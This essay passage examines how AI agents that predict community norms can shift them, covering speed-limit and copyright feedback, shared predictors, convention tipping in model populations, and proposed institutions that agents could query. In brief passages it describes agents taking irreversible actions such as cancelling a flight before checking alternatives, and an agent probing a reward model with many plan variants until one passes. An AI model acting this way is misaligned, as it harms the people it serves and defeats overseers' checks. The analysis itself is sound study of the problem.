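An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. Suppose a trade association condemns a certain kind of delay 70 per cent of the time when the published forecast is 50 per cent, and each further point in the forecast raises that rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable because the association then condemns such delays exactly 75 per cent of the time. A forecast of about 83 per cent has a smaller average squared error, even though the association then condemns them only about 77 per cent of the time, because it pushes decisions further from even odds and so makes them easier to predict. A developer who minimised error in this way would have a reason to make the community more predictable.

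In practice, developers retrain a model on what happened under the previous version. Starting from 50 per cent, the association's forecasts would go to 70, 74, 74.8 and onwards towards 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data change little enough in response to the model. For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, this means that moving the forecast by one unit must move the outcome by less than one unit. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For instance, if a forecast of at least one half always prevented an event and a lower forecast always caused it, the model would alternate between high and low forecasts forever.

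A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest performative loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes later methods with safeguards, one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between models and another that protects underrepresented groups. These results are mostly mathematical and don't show how strongly any real community responds to forecasts.

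### When conduct is evidence of what is allowed

Conventions are especially open to this kind of feedback. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes them as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. An agent that follows a convention therefore adds to the precedent that others will follow.

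The law often refers to custom too. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes how a legal standard based on ordinary practice can move when practice consistently differs from what the standard requires. He imagines a speed limit that varies with the average speed of recent traffic. If people always drive slightly above the limit, it keeps rising.

A similar road can serve as an illustration here; the figures are invented. The community punishes anyone driving more than 5 miles per hour above the average. Humans drive at 60. AI cars predict the limit and drive 1 below it. If a is the share of AI cars and L the current limit, the next limit is

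L′ = (1 − a) × 60 + a × (L − 1) + 5,

which settles at 60 + (5 − a)/(1 − a) as long as some humans are still driving.

| Share of AI cars | Speed of AI cars | Average speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 65 |
| Half | 68 | 64 | 69 |
| Nine in ten | 100 | 96 | 101 |
| All | Rises by 4 each round | Rises by 4 each round | Rises by 4 each round |

Raising the forecast by 1 raises the next limit by a, the share of AI cars, so the limit converges whenever that share is below 100 per cent. With nine AI cars in ten, the limit takes about 34 rounds to come within 1 of its final value.

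At every settled point, the AI cars predict the limit perfectly. They also drive as fast as they can without being punished and never break the rule, so they would do well on both competence and compliance in the formal definition. But the community has gone from punishing people who drive at 70 to accepting 100, without anyone deciding that this was safe. The definition compares a newcomer with an order that other people maintain, but here the AI cars are the newcomers and make up most of the traffic.

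### Caution that narrows what is allowed

The limit rises because the AI cars use almost all of the 5-mph allowance. If they stayed exactly 5 mph below the limit, the limit would remain at 65 whatever their share of traffic. If they stayed 6 mph below and made up nine-tenths of the traffic, the limit would settle at 56. Every human driver would then be breaking the rule while still driving at 60, the speed they had always driven.

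Gibson argues that something similar happens in medicine. A doctor is almost certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an unnecessary ultrasound in case a jury disagrees. If enough doctors do this, the ultrasound becomes part of reasonable care, and a cautious doctor then has to add a biopsy to be safe. He acknowledges that this can't fully explain negligence law, because the same process would lead everyone to drive at two miles per hour.

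*Rights Accretion Redux* (Gibson, 2020) gives an example from copyright law in which users' legal position weakens without a court ruling. Someone who wants to use a copyrighted work has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the owner sues, but buys a licence to avoid the risk. Others do the same. A few years later there is an established market in such licences. Courts treat that market as evidence that a user should have paid, so the chance of winning has fallen to 20 per cent.

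Gibson originally blamed risk aversion, but later decided he had overemphasised it, since legal fees and the threat of an injunction give even a risk-neutral user good reason to buy a licence. This correction makes the argument more relevant to AI agents, because under the formal definition even a risk-neutral agent refrains from an act that is probably permitted if the likely penalty is large enough. When thousands of agents avoid a permitted act for this reason, newcomers who learn the rules by watching what others do may conclude that it is forbidden.

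### Fewer disputes, fewer labels

Agents that avoid doubtful acts also leave courts and trade associations with less to decide. Accurate forecasts have the same effect, because two sides that expect the same result usually settle. Records already omit most conduct for reasons like these, and they would omit more if prediction became widespread.

An agent could test a doubtful act to find out how the community would label it, but each would rather another agent did so. Suppose 1,000 agents each face the earlier one-off choice in which punishment is certain and acting is worth −2 on average, so they all refrain. If one agent acted and everyone saw the result, the other 999 would gain an average of 7 each, or nearly 7,000 in total. Gibson notes the same problem in copyright, where much of the benefit of winning a case goes to people who didn't pay for it.

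The lack of new labels matters most after circumstances change. If every retailer's agent pays within 20 days to be safe, nobody will learn whether suppliers would now accept 40 days, or whether a new kind of supplier needs its money within 10 days. A model tested on the few remaining disputes could still score very well.

### Sharing one mistake

People who forecast a community's reaction make different mistakes, which limits the damage from any one mistake. Suppose each of 20 retailers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a supplier's conduct is punishable. If their mistakes are independent, the supplier will almost never lose all 20 customers, but if they all use the same predictor, it will lose all of them 5 per cent of the time.

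Computer scientists call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that it can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared system is more accurate than each alternative. In their model, two firms hire one after the other, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the same ranking, whereas its own evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently. Under fairly general conditions, at some levels of accuracy, each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither had it.

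Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that this loss is limited. In a more general version of the model, the firms' own choices yield at least half of the best possible total value. They consider this reassuring, but the guarantee requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and losing half of the value would still be serious.

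Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the same company had made them.

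The team also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3 per cent. The higher share alone doesn't show that the models were wrong, because 20 perfect evaluators would all choose the same quarter and exclude everyone else. The evidence of shared error comes from comparing the models with correct answers and human ratings. None of these studies measured errors about social norms, which might be more or less correlated than errors on exam questions.

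*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Developers could therefore sometimes make different models' errors less similar without losing accuracy, and the paper studies the limits of doing so.

However, disagreement can also make norms harder to enforce. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, traders can deter cheating only if they all expect the same label. A shared predictor would give them the same expectation, even when its label was wrong. If every buying agent wrongly expected the community to punish a two-day delay, they would all shun the supplier. Anyone who learned norms by watching punishment would then conclude that a two-day delay was punishable, and the predictor would have become what Sarkar and colleagues call the authoritative institution.

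### When the institution consults the predictor

Suppose a busy trade association starts deciding routine cases by using a model's forecasts of its own decisions. The model, trained on old cases, predicts a fine of 100 for a certain delay, but the members would now impose 200 if they considered the question afresh. If they copy the forecast in every case, the fine stays at 100, and the model appears perfect however often someone tests or retrains it.

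If they decide one case in five independently, the average fine rises to 120, a retrained model predicts 120, and the next average is 136. After ten rounds it is about 189. A fairly small share of independent decisions can correct the model, but slowly, and people whose cases come early still pay the outdated fine.

An AI adjudicator could also overlook mistakes made by AI agents. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers and found that the markers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The overestimate was often larger when both models came from the same company. If an association's model resembled a buying agent's, it might likewise approve the agent's misreadings of the association's rules.

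### Conventions in populations of language models

Researchers have begun to study whether groups of language models form and change conventions without anyone directing them. Most use the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word, and each agent remembers only recent rounds. Groups often settle on a single word.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an early study of this kind. The study found that populations favoured some words even when individual agents started without a preference, and that small groups that always used a different word could overturn an established one. Critics had suggested that the models might be reproducing something from their training data. The reply says the study aimed only to see how such populations behave in a well-known experiment, not to prove that conventions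 emerge under arbitrary conditions. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how much the results reveal about new situations.

The size of the group needed to overturn a convention varies greatly. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of several open-weight models and approximated large ones mathematically. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. Going through an intermediate word sometimes made a change easier, although fewer than 10 per cent of these two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) found that the fewest committed agents were needed when they occupied the best-connected positions.

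These studies are mostly concerned with attackers, but a committed minority doesn't need to be hostile. If a popular buying agent's model always predicted the same payment deadline and never updated, the agent's copies would have much the same effect as a hostile minority.

We can't infer from these results how many copies it would take to change a convention. Human experiments have put the critical share at about 21 to 25 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate it for 7 of 12 models, and none of the estimates fell within that range. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations an emerging but still unreliable method. The naming game also has no punishment, and it matters little which word wins.

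Experiments that mix people and AI agents come closer to the situation on the road. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds in changing pairs. When AI agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more similar than in an all-human group. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23 per cent less similar. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but people described the shape the way the agents did, listing triangles and squares instead of comparing it to a sitting rabbit. They also agreed less with the group's description than people in groups with few agents did.

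The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When the researchers used a weaker model for the agents, the people largely converged among themselves. The groups were small, with only six people in the one dominated by agents, and all the agents came from one model family, so the exact shares at which agreement broke down and recovered may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment shows that people can adapt to agents in ways they don't entirely like, without anyone pressing them to.

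Shared forecasts can also make agents act alike when they would do better making different choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two roads each day. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many others might switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but the pattern lasted for 100 rounds.

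Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The effect was weaker with two other companies' models and when the GPT model used its reasoning mode. Still, the experiment shows that a forecast can be wrong because similar agents believe it, and that the agents may not correct the mistake even when they experience the results every day.

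### Agents that comply but never punish

Hadfield and her co-authors worry that agents that never shun anyone will weaken people's reasons to follow the rules. A variation on the boycott game shows how this could happen. A supplier earns 5 per period from each of 100 buyers and can save 200 by cheating one of them. If 60 of the buyers would refuse to trade with a known cheat for a period, cheating would lose the supplier 300, so it stays honest. Now AI agents that never boycott replace half of the buyers, including half of the 60 who would have boycotted. Cheating would then lose the supplier only 150, so it becomes profitable. The remaining 30 may then stop boycotting too, since their boycott no longer deters cheating.

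Agents that never punish could also mislead other agents about the norm. A newcomer that treats the absence of punishment as approval, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers did, will conclude that the community tolerates cheating.

This result comes from a model, and nobody has yet measured such a decline in a real market. Field observations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggest that language-model agents don't always stay silent. *MoltNet* (2026) looked at 30 Moltbook communities where posts in a machine-readable protocol had intruded and members had discussed them, and found complaints in 21. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that potentially risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that enforced a norm. But complaining is much easier than giving up a cheap supplier, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* leaves open how the replies affect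 what other agents do.

Designers can make agents punish, as the experiments with altars and berries showed. But if those agents share a predictor, they may all punish the same innocent supplier. Enforcement would then be stronger, but the supplier could not escape it by finding a customer who judged it correctly.

### What a community can do about it

The simplest way to keep the speed limit from drifting is to announce a number. As Gibson points out, a fixed limit of 55 formally stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70. Similarly, a trade association could announce a payment deadline instead of leaving retailers to infer one from each other.

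Similar agents may overreact to an announcement. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with a report of travel times on both roads, at least 96 per cent of the agents chose the emptier road in the next round and crowded it instead. But travel times later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

A community could also measure custom only from human conduct. In the speed example, this keeps the limit at 65 as long as people drive at 60. Suppose instead that people adapted by driving halfway between 60 and the average speed of all traffic, and that AI drove nine cars in ten. The limit would then settle at 68.6, compared with 137 if custom were measured from all traffic. The remedy works fairly well even if humans are not completely independent, but it requires a reliable way to tell human drivers from AI ones. It also becomes less informative as people hand over more of their decisions.

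Institutions could keep producing labels by deciding a random sample of cases without seeing any forecast. The sample could include conduct that nobody has complained about, which would also show whether agents were avoiding permitted acts. People affected by a norm can also help. Documentary filmmakers wrote a code of fair practice and persuaded their insurers to accept it, and Gibson admits he was wrong to think that copyright users would never manage to coordinate against excessive licensing.

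American medical law has begun to rely less on custom. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement, an influential summary of the law, adopts a standard of care that customary practice informs but doesn't determine. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that juries may sometimes override customs that fall short of contemporary standards. This would help if doctors had become careless. It does less about Gibson's unnecessary ultrasounds, where custom demands too much, although the restatement also gives weight to evidence-based guidelines.

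A change in norms can be beneficial. If buying agents paid all invoices within a day because prompt payment was easy for them, suppliers might soon regard ten days as late, and most would be better off. But a small retailer that has to wait 30 days for money from its own customers might then lose its suppliers for paying on a schedule they had always accepted. Even if a forecast got both results right, the community would still have to decide whether it wanted the new deadline.

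## Asking the institution instead of predicting it

An agent that can't tell whether suppliers now regard ten days as late could ask someone with the authority to settle the question. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call this normative information seeking and count it as part of competence. But a court that takes months to rule is little use to an agent that places orders all day, so they propose new institutions that could answer large numbers of AI agents quickly.

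### Model Specification Institutions

A Model Specification Institution would define a community's standards for AI agents and apply them to particular cases. To start one, the community would adopt rules for choosing the institution's members, who might form a citizens' assembly, a panel of experts, an online jury or an oversight board.

The members would then deliberate and write a specification document. A retailers' trade association, for example, might commit its members to keeping political pressure out of their agents' choice of suppliers. An agent could probably infer from that commitment alone that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing an official's re-election. It would have more trouble if the official accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, because the answer might depend on whether a court had confirmed the accusation.

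For such cases, the institution would publish a set of worked examples and a reward model that scores conduct by the same standard. Developers could train agents on both. The institution would also run a service that agents could query while they work. The service would either refer the question to a human jury or predict the jury's decision. To keep the predictions accurate, the institution would regularly put real cases to a jury.

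Retailers could choose whether to join the association's scheme. A state could run a similar institution for matters it doesn't leave to individual choice. In the case of the unpaid judgment, the agent could ask whether a valid court order exists, which takes only a lookup.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also propose adapting some existing systems. Certificate authorities, which now vouch for the identity of websites, could certify that an agent meets certain standards and revoke the certificate if the agent no longer meets them. Reputation networks, like the seller ratings on shopping sites, could record how an agent behaves over time. Both require a way to tell agents apart, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for legal regimes to register and identify them.

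### When an agent should ask

A simple rule is to ask the institution whenever the expected loss from guessing wrong exceeds the loss from asking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version that Chow published in 1970. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and c for declining to answer, a classifier should decline whenever its probability for a label lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it declines when that probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

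A buying agent's two possible mistakes rarely lose the same amount. Suppose that paying a supplier three weeks late gains the retailer 10, but brings a certain penalty of 40 if the community forbids it, which the agent thinks has probability p. If the agent would otherwise pay late, asking saves it 30 with probability p. If it would otherwise pay on time, asking gains it 10 with probability 1 − p. A correct answer is therefore worth

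min[30p, 10(1 − p)].

If a query lowers the agent's payoff by 2, the agent should ask whenever p is between about 7 and 80 per cent. If it lowers the payoff by 8, asking is never worthwhile, because an answer is worth at most 7.5. When p is 30 per cent, an answer is worth 7, the same amount by which an uninformed agent fell short of an informed one under the formal definition of competence.

This calculation leaves out the supplier's losses, so an agent that follows it will ask too rarely. An agent that cares only about payoff and can probably hide a late payment won't ask at all, because it will pay late whatever the answer. To comply, an agent would have to count the violation itself as a loss.

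An agent's confidence can also mislead it about when to ask. In the earlier example, the agent searching 1,000 options would see no reason to ask if it trusted its predictor, even though the act it picked was probably forbidden. If it instead asked about each act before choosing it, and moved to the next most profitable one after each "forbidden", it would reach a permissible act after about three questions on average. Asking is a good remedy for this kind of prediction error if the answers are correct. It doesn't help with gaps in the rules, because the institution would confirm that the act is acceptable.

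### Whether models ask at the right time

Language models often don't follow such a rule. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions worth 1 point each and let them consult an expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer the model gave on its own. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of cases. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent hardly changed how often they consulted it.

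The models did ask less when they were more confident, but they were poor at weighing accuracy against cost. In another task, You and colleagues used an external rule that chose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores, and scores rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The rule worked about as well when it used a model's average accuracy as when it used the model's confidence about each question. A developer might therefore do better to have ordinary software around the agent decide when to ask.

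In other tests, agents acted when they should have stopped. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which an agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding out that they couldn't book a suitable replacement. A buying agent could make the same mistake by ending a supplier's contract before asking whether it had good grounds. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

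Training and instructions can help. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions also helped it complete more tasks, including in domains it wasn't trained on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bonagiri and colleagues that telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness.

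### The objection from 2012

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast considered a query system, in which traders could ask an adjudicator how it would label any delivery, and doubted that it would work outside a very small market. They accepted that with two buyers and one seller, such a system might sustain the order even if nobody else could reproduce the adjudicator's reasoning. In larger markets, they expected problems with cost and capacity, and also with privacy, because traders would have to disclose private information before anyone needed a public ruling.

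Cheap AI removes much of the cost of predicting an answer, but asking people is still expensive. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites estimates that mock juries cost from a few thousand dollars to more than 50,000. Careful public deliberation can cost far more. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a 1-million-euro trial with two English councils. In Camden, the first, over 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them then discussed the subject in three online sessions. No community could do that every time an agent had to decide how to handle an invoice.

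Human attention also remains scarce. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose procurement agents all need answers. It proves that no policy based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because every question delays the others. Its method, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, lowered total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules. An institution serving thousands of firms would have to rank questions by urgency, and retailers would have reason to exaggerate how urgent their own questions were.

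Agents might ask fewer questions as they learn. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts by itself in situations close to ones it has asked about and asks in unfamiliar ones. In a related model, from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. But that mentor's policy is fixed, whereas a community's norms can change, so an agent may need to ask again about a situation it knows well.

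Even if the institution could answer questions at little expense, the privacy objection would remain. A retailer that asks how long it may delay paying a supplier reveals that it may be short of cash. It could avoid this by running the institution's published reward model on its own computers, which would also remove the limit on how many questions it could ask. But it would then be relying on a prediction of the institution's answer, and its agent could privately test hundreds of variations of a plan until the model classified one as "acceptable".

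A private answer has a further drawback in the boycott game, where the seller and both buyers must expect the same label. If the service tells only the retailer that a delay is acceptable, the retailer's suppliers may still boycott it. The institution would have to publish its answers, perhaps without names, or give the same answer to suppliers who asked. Suppliers must also be willing to follow the institution's answers. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulated village, an agent that asked a chieftain nobody followed would have been worse off for acting on the answer.

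### When the answer is itself a prediction

An agent that asks because it can't rely on its own forecast may just receive another forecast, though this can still be useful. In the late-payment example, with p at 30 per cent, an answer that is wrong one time in ten is worth 5.4, compared with 7 for an answer that is always right. But if the service runs the same model as the agent on the same information, its answer is worth nothing, because the agent would have predicted it anyway.

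Some evidence suggests that models can predict ordinary people's judgments. Arbel repeated three studies of lay judgment with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the human subjects, the models gave more weight to whether conduct was customary than to its costs and benefits when judging negligence, and rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

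A jury's verdict depends on how much each factor matters, and simulations of one real panel failed to reproduce its verdict. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. It created 498 agents for each of six models, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, between 29 and 89 per cent of the agents who took a side wanted to resume, depending on the model, compared with 57 per cent of the real panel. By the end, 59.2 per cent of the real panel was in favour, while all six simulations had a majority against.

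The simulated discussion was much thinner than the panel's three-day session, but this doesn't seem to have driven the result, since agents that never saw one another's arguments reached similar positions. Jang and colleagues used general-purpose models with short personal profiles, so a model trained on a particular jury's past verdicts might do better. But good average accuracy alone wouldn't show that it represented the community. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) warns that simulated publics can match recognisable political patterns and still lose the diversity of the people they represent.

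*Justice After Identity* (2026) objects to replacing participants with simulations, even good ones, and calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". The objection is strongest when someone has a new argument to make, as the just-in-time manufacturer does. An institution could partly address the objection by letting either side demand a real hearing.

It would also have to decide whether a prediction protects someone who relied on it. Suppose the service tells a retailer that a 30-day payment delay is acceptable and a jury later disagrees. If the retailer can still face a boycott, the service has only given advice. If the answer protects the retailer, the model has in effect become the classification institution for every case that no jury hears. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the retailer for that payment and apply the jury's ruling to later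 ones.

### Checking the predictor against real juries

The proposed check on the predictor resembles an audit. Suppose the service answers 10,000 questions and predicts "acceptable" for 80 per cent of them. The institution puts a random 200 to juries, who don't see the predictions because they might copy them. The service predicted "acceptable" for 164 of the 200. The juries agree on 134 of those and also accept 8 acts that the service labelled unacceptable, for a total of 142. The service was therefore too lenient by 22 in 200, or 11 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 questions is 69 per cent, give or take about 6 points. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased.

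That estimate is useful to the institution but not to a retailer with a single question. The juries disagreed with the service in 38 of the 200 cases, so about 1,900 of the 10,000 answers probably differ from what a jury would have decided, and nobody knows which ones. Some of the disagreement may be label noise, since a second jury might not agree with the first. A random sample also catches few unusual cases. A kind of dispute that makes up 1 per cent of the questions would appear in the sample only about twice.

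The institution could send juries more of the unfamiliar or high-stakes cases and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a method that uses model judgments to guide which cases people check. A second model would be a poor substitute for the jury, because it might share the first one's errors. Any sample of the agents' questions will miss every case in which an agent was wrongly certain and never asked. To find those cases, the institution would have to examine agents' actions as well as their questions.

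### Systems already in use

Some companies already let AI agents refer questions to people. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose AI customer-service agents follow rules for passing cases to staff. The company can adjust the thresholds for doing so when it is short of people. The staff speak for the company, though, not for a wider community.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system closer to the court-order lookup. It treats an answer as correct only if it can be traced to a source text that applies to the question. This is a sensible safeguard against relying on an outdated rule, but questions that no document answers still need the jury.

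### Who would control the answers

Keeping AI developers from choosing an institution's members wouldn't be enough to make it neutral. The retailers' association could credibly write a rule against political pressure, but it wouldn't be neutral about late payment in the way Hadfield and Weingast require. For its answers on that subject to count, it would need to give suppliers seats.

Whoever trains the predictor, describes the cases and decides which ones reach a jury would also have a lot of power. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) applies the term "democratic AI" both to systems that democratic bodies substantively influence and to systems they directly control. A jury that hears 200 cases out of 10,000 influences the predictor's answers in the rest, but it controls them only if someone has to correct the predictor when the jury disagrees with it.

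Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected US citizens choose three "constitutions" for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that set this condition. The candidate documents would come from AI companies, research organisations and large public petitions, and a federal centre would analyse them before the council chose. This would take less work than convening a jury for each hard case, but the citizens could choose only among texts that others had written, and an agent with a question about a particular supplier would still have to interpret the adopted constitution.

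Random selection may not satisfy the public either. *AI and democratic publics* argues that such deliberative bodies have not achieved what they were meant to, and its main example is the assemblies President Macron set up in France.
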